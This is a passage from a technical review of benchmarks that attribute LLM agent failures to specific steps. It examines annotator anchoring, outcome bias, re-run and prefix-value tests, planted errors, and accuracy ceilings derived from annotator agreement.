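| Customer service | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 45.3% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 55.8% | 10.5% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.4% | 17.4% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.8% | 17.4% |

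Qi and colleagues correctly point out that the match rates vary and that no single model consistently determines the labels. But the rates would also vary if annotators had always copied whichever of the three suggestions looked best. For the coding runs, the three rates add up to 136%, so every final label could match at least one suggestion. It's also possible that as many as 44% match none. Qi and colleagues could narrow this down by publishing the share that match none.

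Even that wouldn't settle the matter, because when a human label matches a model's suggestion, the annotator may have copied the model or found the right step independently.

The last column of the table doesn't separate these explanations either. GPT-5.4 matched 55.8% of the coding labels when annotators could see its answers and 10.5% when they could not. Much of that gap could come from the failure details, since knowing which test failed makes the faulty code much easier to find. But anchoring would also widen the gap, because the annotators had seen only the first set of answers.

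Qi and colleagues could test whether seeing the models' answers influenced the annotators' labels by giving each model the same prompt again, with the same failure details, and collecting new answers. Both sets of answers would come from the same models and prompts, so if the answers shown to annotators match the final labels more often than the new ones do, the difference must come from the annotators having seen them. This test would need no new human labels, but the models would have to be run with enough randomness for their answers to vary.

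Experiments with other kinds of text suggest that the concern is real. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions anchored crowdworkers' answers on a deliberately ambiguous task. It leaves open whether specialists would be more willing to reject a bad suggestion. Failure annotators may be, since they are usually developers or computer science students. But checking a suggestion properly can mean reading a log for half an hour, which gives them a strong incentive to accept a plausible one.

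Strong anchoring can have little effect on the agreement rate. Suppose that two unaided annotators choose the same step in 40% of runs, and that each matches a certain model in 30%. If each then sees the model's answer and independently adopts it in a random half of the runs, their agreement with each other rises only from 40% to 50%, but their agreement with the model rises from 30% to 65%. If that model were then tested against one annotator's labels, its score would be more than double what it would have been with unaided labels.

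This matters for TrajErrBench because the same three models produced some of the coding runs, suggested labels to the annotators, and were then among the methods that Qi and colleagues scored against those labels.

### What the log leaves out

Annotators also depend on what the log contains. The Who&When logs omit much of what the agents received, including each agent's instructions, the part of the conversation it could see, and information that the system inserted into its prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore considered at least 21% of the runs, or about 39, too unclear to attribute reliably.

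The 21% is within the range of the percentages of labels that the Who&When experts marked as uncertain. If the two sets of runs mostly overlap, the experts at least noticed the gaps. Otherwise, they were often confident about cases they could not have settled from the logs. Chen and colleagues don't compare their list with the experts' uncertain labels or explain how they chose the runs in the 21%. Discussion would not have helped much, because three people who haven't seen an agent's prompt can only agree on a guess about its contents.

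Chen and colleagues also tested how much models depend on the missing material. They gave GPT-4o their own complete records and then removed parts of them.

| Record given to GPT-4o in one prompt | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 62% | 28% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 54% | 18% |
| Without the inputs and the description of the system | 51% | 16% |

The experiment shows that the inputs often help identify the step that a fully informed annotator would choose. It doesn't measure how much worse people would do without the complete records, because the annotators who wrote the answer key had them.

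The Who&When experts could fill some of the gaps. When an agent had used a web browser, they visited the same sites to find out whether the sites lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it. But websites change, so an expert who visits a page weeks after the run may blame an agent for overlooking something that wasn't there at the time.

Sometimes only incomplete logs are available. Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark with only the agents' outputs can suit people debugging an agent on someone else's platform. For that use, the label should record when the log doesn't contain enough information to choose a step.

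### Knowing how the run ended

People who annotate failed runs know from the start that something went wrong, and often know exactly what. This knowledge can make the outcome seem more predictable than it was (hindsight bias) and make a decision seem worse because it turned out badly (outcome bias).

Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated outcome bias in a series of experiments on medical decisions and gambles. Participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, even though they knew they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. When asked, they said they should not take the outcome into account, but they did so anyway.

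Medical case review is a closer parallel to failure attribution, since experts read the record of something that went wrong and judge the decisions in it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to review 21 cases of patient injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in the severity of the injury. The reviewers didn't know the purpose of the study. They rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and 28 points more often when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

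More recent experiments have found smaller or less consistent effects. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored decisions in six ambiguous cases. Only the last sentence of each case revealed whether the patient did well. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* tested 191 clinicians on four cases. Bad outcomes lowered the ratings in three cases, but not in the one designed to show excellent care. Knowing the outcome may therefore have little effect on how annotators judge steps that are clearly right, and more on how they judge the borderline steps they are likely to disagree about.

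Reviewers can disagree even when they all know the outcome. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) describes a study by Rodney Hayward and Hofer of 383 reviews of 111 deaths in US veterans' hospitals. All the reviewers knew that the patient had died. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, they judged that better care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but they considered only 6% probably or definitely preventable, and they did not all agree. In a commentary published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2001), an expert noted that the 6% was remarkably close to the 8% in an earlier study. Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual cases. Two teams of annotators might each blame the planning agent for 30% of failures, but in different runs.

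Whether it is a problem for annotators to know the outcome depends on what the label means. Under the LongRCA and TrajErrBench definitions, annotators identify the cause of a failure, so they need to know what the failure was. Under Traverse's definition, annotators judge whether a step was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, but the interface for the science runs showed them the correct answer as well as the agent's. If an agent chooses between two reasonable statistical tests and gets the wrong result, an annotator who can see the right result may call that choice a mistake, even though nothing in the data favoured the other test.

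The science labels in Traverse follow the outcome closely. Annotators found a mistake in 72% of the failed science runs and only 4% of the successful ones, compared with 50% and 44% in software engineering. The science labels could still be accurate, because the runs are short and an agent that makes a mistake has little chance to recover. But outcome bias would produce the same pattern. An experiment like Caplan's could distinguish the two explanations by giving different annotators the same run with different verdicts.

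AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises against revealing the outcome to reviewers who classify diagnostic mistakes. Researchers who want annotators to find an agent's first mistake could similarly mix successful and failed runs and hide both the verdict and the correct answer. Annotators would then miss some mistakes, particularly in technical fields where they can't easily check the agent's work without the answer. As a compromise, researchers could have annotators choose a step first, then show them the answer and let them revise their choice. Keeping both labels would let researchers count how often seeing the answer changed an annotator's mind.

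## Testing labels by re-running the agent

When an annotator names the step that caused a failure, the label implies that the run would have gone better if that step had gone differently. Researchers can test this by returning the agent to the moment before the step, replacing the action and letting the agent continue. The result depends on the replacement, so the same label can fail one version of the test and pass another. If the agent chooses again, the test compares the original action with the agent's usual behaviour, whereas if someone supplies a correct action, the test compares the original with what the agent should have done.

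### Restoring a run

Before changing a step, researchers have to restore everything that could affect the agent's next decision, including its files, web pages, tools and earlier messages. An ordinary log doesn't contain all of this. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not replay the published Who&When runs from the message logs, so they ran the same tasks again and collected new failures. Their experiments therefore tested their own explanations of the new failures, not the human labels in Who&When.

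Even after a perfect restoration, one successful re-run with a corrected step is weak evidence that the step caused the failure, because agents act partly at random and might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. *MASIF* (2026) restored failed runs of multi-agent systems and let them continue with the suspect step unchanged. For MathChat, a system that solves maths problems, 42.1% of the failed runs then succeeded, and correcting the step brought no clear further benefit. In four of the seven configurations tested, correcting the step rescued substantially more runs than re-running alone.

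In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compare a replacement action with the agent's original action. They restore a run to the point before a chosen step, execute the replacement, and let the same agent finish. They do this five times, then repeat the procedure with the original action as a placebo. Their measure, causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates. If the replacement leads to success four times out of five and the original action once, the causal repair is 60 percentage points.

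### Prefix value

Shen and colleagues don't supply a replacement action. They restart the agent from many points in a failed run and watch how its chances change. The prefix value at a point is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there:

*V*(*h*ₜ) = Pr(success | *h*ₜ, agent, remaining step budget)

Here *h*ₜ is the history up to and including step *t*. At the start of the run, the prefix value is the agent's pass rate on the task. At the end of a failed run, it is 0. The drop at step *t* is the value lost there:

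Δₜ = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ)

The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the drops in a failed run add up to the pass rate. Dividing each drop by the pass rate gives that step's share of the loss. A negative drop means the agent partly recovered.

In the hotel run from an earlier section, the values might look like this, with every other step leaving the agents' chances unchanged:

| Point in the run | Prefix value | Drop | Share of the loss |
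|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | | |
| Step 2: hotel agent misreads the price | 0.25 | 0.35 | 58% |
| Step 6: verifier approves without checking | 0.05 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Step 8: non-refundable booking | 0 | 0.05 | 8% |

Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop, which is step 2 in this example. Their point of no return is the earliest step from which they can show, with 95% confidence at each point they test, that the prefix value stays below 0.15. With enough restarts, that would be step 6, because by then only one run in twenty would still succeed. TraceElephant formally defines failure as inevitable only when no continuation can succeed, which would not be the case until step 8.

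To measure prefix values on real runs, Shen and colleagues used a coding agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, with a limit of 100 steps. The agent made eight attempts at each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. The researchers studied only failures from the 21 tasks that the agent solved two to six times.

For each run, the researchers started a fresh copy of the task's environment, re-ran the recorded commands in order, and compared every output and the set of changed files with those from the original run. If anything differed beyond details such as timestamps, they dropped the run. Of the 94 runs, 70 passed this check, and the study included 47 runs in which the agent had failed its task.

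The researchers saved the environment every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that, then restarted the agent eight times from each saved point. Where the success rates at neighbouring points differed by at least 0.25, they tested steps in between to narrow down the drop. They then increased the number of restarts to 32 on each side of the largest drop. To certify a point of no return, they required 24 restarts with no successes. Testing a run took 331 restarts on average.

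Only 17 of the 47 failures were what Shen and colleagues call cliffs, in which one step accounts for at least half the total loss in the agent's chance of success. The other 30 were erosions, in which the loss was spread over several steps. An annotator who must choose a single step in an erosion has to leave out most of the loss.

### Where the labels fell

Four OpenAI models each read the 47 failed runs and looked for the first mistake, using the instructions from Traverse. They named a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. Of the 162 labels, 67 came before the decisive drop, 7 fell on it, 45 came after it but no later than the point of no return, and 43 came after the point of no return.

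The seven matches come from only three runs. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave the same answer on 44 of the 47 runs, so the 162 labels are far from independent.

The location of the decisive drop is also uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of repetitions. A model's answer could therefore differ from the reported decisive step because the reported step is wrong.

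Shen and colleagues avoided this problem with a more direct test. They restarted the agent at least 16 times immediately before and after each labelled step they probed. Of 95 distinct steps, 64 showed no drop, 27 showed a drop below 0.2, and 4 showed a larger one. Small drops are easy to miss with 16 restarts on each side. For example, if the true value fell from 0.35 to 0.25, the measured drop would be zero or negative about a third of the time. But noise is unlikely to have hidden many large drops.

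In one run on the plotting library matplotlib, the agent had confirmed a bug in subfigure spacing and was reading the right class at step 5. Nine of 32 restarts from there succeeded. At step 6, it decided the problem must lie in a different class and searched for that one, and none of 32 restarts from there succeeded. Three of the four models marked step 17, where the agent first set out the wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth, OpenAI's o3, marked step 49, a test run that passed.

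The evidence about human labels is much thinner, because it comes from one person. An annotator with a software-engineering background read 30 of the failed runs and 10 successful ones, without knowing the outcomes or seeing the models' answers. The annotator found a mistake in 23 of the failures and in one of the successes. Of the 23 labels on failures:

- 3 came before the decisive drop.
- 2 fell in the interval that contained it.
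- 8 came after it, but no later than the point of no return.
- 10 came after the point of no return.

One of the two matches is loose, because Shen and colleagues had located that drop only to within a ten-step interval. They had measured the prefix value on both sides of 10 of the annotator's 23 steps, and it did not drop at 5 of them. With so few steps, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 24% to 76%. The 10 measured steps are also not a random sample. Shen and colleagues' label tests covered the steps that the four models had named, and nine of the annotator's 23 labels coincide with one of those, so most of the 10 are probably steps that a model had also named.

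### The usual action and the correct action

Shen and colleagues count a label as marking a symptom if it comes after the decisive drop or at a step where the prefix value doesn't drop. By this rule, 81% of the models' labels and 83% of the annotator's mark symptoms, but prefix value can't establish that most of these labels are wrong.

The prefix value before a step is an average over everything the agent might do next, weighted by how likely it is to do it. A drop therefore shows how much worse the actual action was than the agent's usual behaviour. The definition of a decisive error in Who&When compares the action with a correct one. If *a*′ is the correct action at step *t*, the two comparisons are:

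- drop in prefix value = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ)
- gain from correction = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *a*′) − *V*(*h*ₜ)

Suppose an agent reaches a step where the right action would give it a 90% chance of success, but 95% of the time it takes a wrong action that always leads to failure. Its prefix value is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 before the step and 0 after the wrong action. The value drops by only 0.045, even though correcting the action would raise the chance of success from 0 to 90%.

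An annotator who marked this step would have found a decisive error by almost any definition, but Shen and colleagues' test would probably count against the label. If they restarted the agent 16 times from just before the step, there would be a 48% chance that every run failed, and they would then record no drop. The step could also come after the point of no return, because the agent's chances of success were already below 0.15 before the mistake. That point marks where this agent can no longer be expected to rescue itself, though someone else might still rescue the run with one good action.

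Shen and colleagues would have excluded a task with a pass rate of 4.5%, but the same mistake can occur in a task they would include. Suppose that the agent first chooses between two sensible approaches, each half the time. The first succeeds 90% of the time. The second leads to the difficult step just described and succeeds 4.5% of the time. The task's pass rate is then 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.045, or about 0.47. In a run that takes the second approach and fails, choosing that approach lowers the chance of success by about 0.43, and the later mistake lowers it by the remaining 0.045. About 90% of the total drop therefore comes from a reasonable choice and only 10% from the mistake.

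This is useful to a program that decides when to abandon a run, because an agent that has taken the second approach will probably fail. A developer who wants to improve the agent should look at the later mistake instead. Teaching the agent to avoid the second approach would also raise its pass rate but leave the weakness in place for other tasks.

Shen and colleagues focus mainly on the first use, and their evidence for it is good. They calculated that restarting the task from the beginning whenever a fresh attempt was worth at least 0.10 more than continuing would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at a model's label instead would lower expected success by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the models also found mistakes in runs that were going to succeed. In 240 real restarts at the recommended points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with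 an estimated 26% if it had continued.

Prefix value gives stronger evidence for a label than against one. If the value drops by 0.4 at a step, at least one other action available to the agent would have left its chance of success at least 0.4 higher. The agent could therefore have done better at that step, even if its choice was reasonable given what it knew. A drop of zero shows only that the agent did no worse than it usually does from that point.

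To test whether the annotator's labels mark decisive errors, someone would have to write a correct action for each of the 23 steps, insert it and let the agent continue. If success rose at most of the steps with no measured drop, the labels would be valid by the Who&When standard but still poor guides to when to restart a run. If success stayed near zero, the case that the labels mark symptoms would be much stronger.

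### Which failures prefix value can examine

The study's sample also limits its implications for failure attribution benchmarks. Shen and colleagues needed tasks of middling difficulty, because prefix value can hardly fall when an agent almost never succeeds. But those tasks produce only a minority of failures. In their results table, the first agent failed 380 of its 1,200 attempts, and 280 of those failures came from tasks that it solved at most once in eight attempts. Only 84, or 22%, came from the 21 tasks in the study.

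About a quarter of the selected runs had to be dropped because their commands printed different values when replayed. All the tasks involve fixing software in a container without network access, which is much easier to restore than a live website.

A second agent, built on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results on 60 failures from 33 tasks. The four models picked the decisive step in 14 of their 240 answers, and the prefix value did not drop at 63% of the steps measured. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to one agent, although both agents come from the same model family and used the same software. The human annotator labelled only the first agent's runs.

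The step budget affects the results too. A restart from step 60 has only 40 steps left, so a prefix value can be low because the agent runs out of steps. For the first agent, 31% of restarts used up the budget. When Shen and colleagues gave ten of its runs the full budget at every restart, the estimated decisive step moved later in four of them.

### Correcting the step

For the correction test in *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The simulation is deterministic, so they can restore any earlier state exactly and check that a replay reproduces every recorded output. They selected 62 failures in which the agent rarely recovered by itself. Replaying its original action led to success 3.5% of the time on average. Thirteen models then each chose one step in every run and wrote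 one replacement action for it.

The best model, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points. One well-chosen action can therefore rescue many runs that the agent would almost never rescue alone. Prefix value has little to detect in such runs. For 5 of the 62 runs, none of the thirteen models found a repair. Those runs may have no single step that could save them, or the models may have missed it.

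The correction must not supply the answer. If the task is to answer a question, someone who knows the answer can fix almost any failed run by replacing the final message, which would make the last step look decisive. Canale and Soulis limit each correction to a single action and remove free text that could instruct the agent. Under these rules, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

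A successful correction also doesn't show that the step was the earliest cause. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score rewards any effective intervention, wherever it comes in the run. In the hotel example, making the verifier open the listing at step 6 could save the booking, but the misreading at step 2 would still be the earlier error. To confirm that a label marks the earliest decisive error, researchers would also have to correct the mistakes before it and show that those corrections don't prevent the failure.

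### DoVer's interventions

In *DoVer*, a model proposes an explanation for a failure and then tests it. Ma and colleagues split each run into trials, with a new trial starting wherever the agents made a new plan. For each trial, a model names a suspect step and edits either the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator to another agent. The system keeps everything before that step, applies the edit and continues. Ma and colleagues repeat this three times for each edit.

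An explanation counts as validated if at least two of the three re-runs succeed. It is refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two re-runs but get hardly any closer to the answer, and partially validated if they make clear progress but succeed in fewer than two re-runs. All other cases are inconclusive, usually because the agents did not follow the edited instruction.

| Tasks | Trials edited | Re-runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
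|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The success rates are shares of re-runs, not of failed tasks. A failed GAIA task from Who&When had about four separately edited trials, so the share of tasks that at least one edit repaired could be considerably higher than 17.6%.

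Ma and colleagues had no control in which the system continued without an edit. This matters most for the 49.0% on GSMPlus, because *MASIF* covers the same system and type of problem, and 42.1% of failed runs there succeeded on replay alone. The underlying models may differ, so we can't just subtract one figure from the other. But if a re-run with no useful change succeeds 42.1% of the time, a useless edit has about a 38% chance of succeeding in at least two of three attempts, which is enough for its explanation to count as validated under DoVer's rule.

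The inconclusive results have a different cause. In one run, the edited instruction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a research paper. The agent had no tool to do this, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link. Ma and colleagues later added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF documents, after which DoVer's edits could solve three previously inconclusive tasks. The "correct action" in a definition of decisive error may therefore be one the agent cannot take. The developer then needs to change the tools, and a label that blames the agent's decision will point to the wrong repair.

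Ma and colleagues also found failures that any of several edits could repair. One Who&When run contains four trials with different strategies. The browsing agent scrolled through a site in the first trial and used the site's calendar in the second. These strategies failed for different reasons, and correcting either might have been enough. They conclude that asking for a single responsible step is often ill-posed. A benchmark can still use the earliest step whose correction would repair the run as its label, but a method that returns a later one may have found an equally good repair.

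### Why TraceElephant's replay stops after three steps

Chen and colleagues released TraceElephant with environments in which researchers can re-run the agents. One of the attribution methods they tested does this. It proposes up to three candidate steps, describes what should have happened at each, and changes the agent's input to prevent the suspected mistake. It then checks over the next three steps whether the agent behaves as expected and whether the original problem returns.

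Chen and colleagues give two reasons for not continuing the re-run to the end. They found that many failures come from problems in the design of the whole system, so a run may fail even after a good correction. Random variation and tool errors also accumulate over a long continuation and obscure the correction's effect. They also found that continuing for fewer than three steps often revealed no meaningful change. They describe the result as a check of local responsibility, not as proof that correcting the step would have made the run succeed.

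This reasoning makes sense for debugging. If an agent stops misreading prices after a correction, the developer has learned something even if the booking later fails for another reason. But the three-step test can't confirm that an error was decisive, because that requires the outcome to change. The method's model also writes the description of what should happen, so if its diagnosis is wrong, the standard for judging that diagnosis may be wrong too. Replay only modestly improved agreement with the human labels, raising exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

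If their first reason is right and many runs would fail even after a correction at the labelled step, then the labelled steps in those runs are not decisive errors, in the sense of single errors whose correction would lead the same agents to success.

### Errors planted in successful runs

Researchers can also create a failure whose origin they already know, instead of testing a label after a failure. They take a successful run, replace one action with a faulty one and let the agents continue. If the task now fails, they label the altered step as the cause. No human has to read the run, so this method produces many labels. According to *ReCast*, Who&When Pro contains 12,326 such failures, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks.

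Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used this method for part of a training set of more than 2,000 labelled failures. They write that an altered step followed by failure is the decisive error "by definition". This holds only if the re-run would have succeeded without the alteration. Suppose an agent succeeded in the original run but had only a 50% chance of success from some point onward. If the researchers make a harmless change at that point and re-run the later steps, about half the re-runs will fail anyway, and the harmless change will be labelled the decisive error.

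Other researchers have reduced this risk. *Aegis* (2025) fixes the random seed for its original runs and makes the model always choose its most likely output. *VERSE* (2026) replays each successful coding run unchanged before planting an error, and continues only if the run still solves the task. Who&When Pro also replays the successful steps before the planted error, using saved tool results, as *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes.

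Even in a deterministic system, a change of outcome doesn't prove that the planted action was a serious mistake. A small change in wording can lead an agent to act differently afterward, and the run may then fail for unrelated reasons. To measure how harmful the planted action is, researchers would have to run the agent many times both with and without it.

The other part of AgenTracer's data comes from runs that failed naturally. A model that can see the correct solution works through the steps in order. At each step, it proposes a small correction without giving away the whole solution, and the system re-runs the remaining steps. The label goes to the first step whose re-run succeeds. The published procedure uses one re-run per step and, as Canale and Soulis point out, no placebo. As with *CausalFlow*'s responsibility score, a lucky re-run can put the label on a harmless step. Because the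 search starts at the beginning of the run, these mislabeled steps will tend to be early.

With good controls, researchers who plant an error in a successful run know that the change at that step made the run fail, which human annotation cannot establish. This doesn't settle every question about responsibility. If a verifier later approves the planted error, TraceElephant's prose rule would label the verifier as responsible. The successful run may also have contained an earlier mistake that was harmless without the planted error.

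Planted errors also seem easier to find than natural ones, even for models that weren't trained on them, as Duan and colleagues' ranker was. In *ReCast*, GPT-5.6 Luna read runs one step at a time without special training and found the labelled step in 63.6% of text runs from Who&When Pro and 32.0% of the short runs from Who&When. Corrected for guessing, which works better on Who&When Pro's shorter runs, the scores are 0.51 and 0.19. The same model reached 54.4% on AFTraj-2K, a dataset of planted and natural failures whose runs average 11.5 turns. Either cleaner labels or more obvious errors could explain some of these higher scores.

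Planted errors are likely to be conspicuous because researchers usually insert them into runs where the agent was doing well, so its usual action was probably close to the correct one. Replacing that action with a harmful one causes a large drop in prefix value, and restoring it rescues the run, so both kinds of comparison identify the same step.

Natural failures often come from tasks that the agent can rarely solve. On these tasks, its usual action may be wrong, and it may make several mistakes before and after the one that an annotator marks, as in Qi and colleagues' pilot study. The planting method starts from successful runs, so it under-represents these tasks and omits those that the agent never solves. A method that scores well on planted errors can find an inserted action in an otherwise competent run, but this may be little help when the agent's usual actions cause the failure.

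## What an accuracy score measures when labels are disputed

We can use the agreement rate between annotators to roughly estimate how much disputed labels lower a method's exact-step accuracy, but not to detect mistakes that the method and the annotators share.

### The highest score a method can expect

Suppose that annotators choose step *t* of run *i* with probability *p*ᵢ(*t*), and that the key contains one annotator's choice, picked at random. A method that names step *m*ᵢ matches the key with probability *p*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ), so its expected accuracy over *n* runs is the average of these probabilities:

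expected accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ)

The method's chance of being marked correct is therefore the share of annotators who would choose the same answer. Suppose that in the hotel run from an earlier section, 50% of annotators would choose step 2 (the misread price), 30% step 6 (the careless verifier) and 20% step 8 (the booking). A method that answers step 2 has a 50% chance of being marked correct, the highest of any answer.

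A method that always named the most popular step would reach the highest possible expected accuracy:

*C* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₜ *p*ᵢ(*t*)

We can't calculate this ceiling directly, because most runs in a real benchmark have only one or two labels. But some studies report the exact agreement, *A*. Two annotators both choose step *t* with probability *p*ᵢ(*t*)², so

*A* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₜ *p*ᵢ(*t*)²

The ceiling *C* and the agreement *A* always satisfy *A* ≤ *C* ≤ √*A*. To prove this, let *M* be the largest probability in a run and *a* the agreement on that run.

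- No probability exceeds *M*, so *p*(*t*)² ≤ *M* × *p*(*t*) for every step. The probabilities add up to 1, so adding over the steps gives *a* ≤ *M*. Averaging over the runs gives *A* ≤ *C*.
- *M*² is one of the terms that make up *a*, so *M* ≤ √*a*. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so *C* ≤ √*A*.

In the hotel run, *a* is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 and its square root is 0.62. The best possible score, 0.50, lies between them.

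Pairs of students labelling LongRCA Bench agreed on the exact step 40.3% of the time, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 40% and 63%, depending on how the disagreement is spread. If annotators were unanimous on 40% of the runs and chose steps almost at random on the rest, the ceiling would be 40%. If, in every run, 63% of annotators chose the same step and the others scattered, agreement would still be 40% but the ceiling would be 63%. Two labels per run are not enough to tell these cases apart.

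The best method on the full benchmark, RCTA, scores 24.1%. For a fairer comparison, Zhang, Feng and colleagues also scored it on the 294 runs with more than one label, using one randomly chosen human label per run. It averaged 23.5%, well below the lowest possible ceiling, so noisy labels alone don't explain the low score. Sampling error in the agreement rate doesn't change this, since the rate is unlikely to be below 35%.

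The lower limit, *A*, is also the expected score of another annotator from the same pool. A student would match another student's label 40.3% of the time, about 17 percentage points more often than RCTA does.

Researchers in other fields have often treated this human score as the most a machine could achieve. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of 13 languages, adopts the hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, dispute this view using simulations. The inequality supports them. An individual annotator sometimes disagrees with the majority, so a method that always gives the majority's answer will match a randomly chosen annotator more often than another annotator does.

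Human scores can still show that a task is feasible. For the safety dataset ATBench, Li, Luo and colleagues asked three people to classify how the agent had behaved unsafely in 50 runs. Their answers matched the final labels 60%, 70% and 72% of the time, while the best model scored 16.5% on the benchmark. Unclear categories must cause some of the model's errors, but the people had to use the same categories.

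### When the ceiling does not apply

The proof treats the labels for a run as independent draws from the same probabilities, as if the annotators were interchangeable. This assumption can fail badly when a few people with strong habits write all the labels. Suppose one of two annotators always marks the origin of the failure and the other always marks the last chance to prevent it. On runs where those steps differ, the annotators never agree, so the formula gives a ceiling of zero. But if each annotator wrote half of the answer key for those runs, a method that always names the origin would score 50%, and a method that can tell who labelled each run could score 100%. The problem matters less for LongRCA, which had 22 annotators.

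Models can also learn the habits of the team that labelled their data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had found that experts agreed with each other on 82% to 88% of such recordings. On TUAB, a dataset that one team labelled, the models' accuracy was not limited by this range, apparently because they had learned to reproduce the team's judgement. A failure attribution method trained on Who&When might similarly learn the preferences of its three expert labellers.

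The answer key may also combine several annotators' labels instead of using one at random. For TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues used the step that at least two of three annotators chose, and dropped the coding runs that had no such step. How this affects the accuracy ceiling depends on why people disagree.

Suppose again that 63% of annotators favour one step in every run and the others never agree with each other. At least two of three annotators will choose the favourite in about 70% of runs. Only those runs stay in the benchmark, so the favourite is always the key and the ceiling rises from 63% to 100%. But if annotators are evenly split between two steps, at least two of the three will always agree, and the winning step is random, so the ceiling stays at 50%. Voting therefore removes scattered mistakes but doesn't resolve a real difference of interpretation.

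In LongRCA, two experts reviewed the disagreements and chose the final labels. All six methods that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested scored slightly lower against these final labels than against the random student labels. RCTA scored 21.8% against the final labels and 23.5% against the student labels. ECHO, an earlier method in which several model-based analysts vote, scored 17.0% and 17.6%. If most students who disagreed had simply overlooked an answer that the experts then restored, we would expect good methods to score higher against the final labels.

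These differences are small, and chance may explain some of them. The experts may also have preferred subtle early steps that models overlook, or the models and the students may tend to make the same mistakes.

### Correcting a score for wrong labels

The ceiling is about agreement with annotators, but a developer wants to know how often a method finds the actual cause. Assume that each run has one correct step. Let *q* be the share of runs on which the method names it, *c* the share of labels that are correct, and *S* the observed accuracy. The method matches the label when both are right or when both name the same wrong step. If the method is equally likely to be right whether or not the label is, then

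*S* = *qc* + *s*

where *s* is the share of runs with a shared mistake. If mistakes never coincide, *s* is zero and we can recover the true accuracy by dividing: *q* = *S* / *c*.

We can apply this to LongRCA by making the same assumption about the students, that two of them agree only when both are right. If all runs are also equally hard, then *A* = *c*², which makes *c* about 63%. RCTA's corrected score is then 37% instead of 23.5%, because some of the answers marked wrong were right.

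Under these assumptions, the observed score can only be too low. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result, that accuracy against combined human labels is a lower bound on true accuracy. But no such bound can hold if a method can make the same mistakes as the annotators.

Suppose that 60% of the labels in a benchmark mark the true cause and the other 40% mark the first visible symptom. A method that always blames the first visible symptom, and is therefore always wrong, will match 40% of the labels. Dividing by 0.6 gives a "corrected" accuracy of 67%, although the method's true accuracy is zero. The correction increases the error here because it counts every match as a correct answer and then scales the total up.

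Without any assumption about shared mistakes, we can only say that the true accuracy differs from the observed accuracy by at most the share of wrong labels. If 37% of LongRCA's student labels are wrong, RCTA's true accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, and agreement statistics can't narrow this range.

People and models seem to choose the same questionable steps. In the re-run study from the previous section, Shen and colleagues found that their human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer on 15 of 30 failed runs. The annotator answered "no mistake" only seven times, so the two chose the same step in at least eight runs. Only one of Claude's labels fell in the interval where the agent's chance of success dropped most, so at least seven of the steps they agreed on were outside it.

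If the annotator's labels had been the answer key, Claude would have scored 50%. Claude's matches with the annotator aren't necessarily shared errors, because a label outside the largest drop can still mark a real mistake. But a reader who saw only the 50% would have no reason to check whether any were.

### A second reading of Who&When

For *DoVer*, Ma and colleagues went back to the GAIA questions among the Magentic-One runs in Who&When and annotated 29 runs themselves. They considered the published label uncertain in 14 of them, for three reasons that sometimes overlapped:

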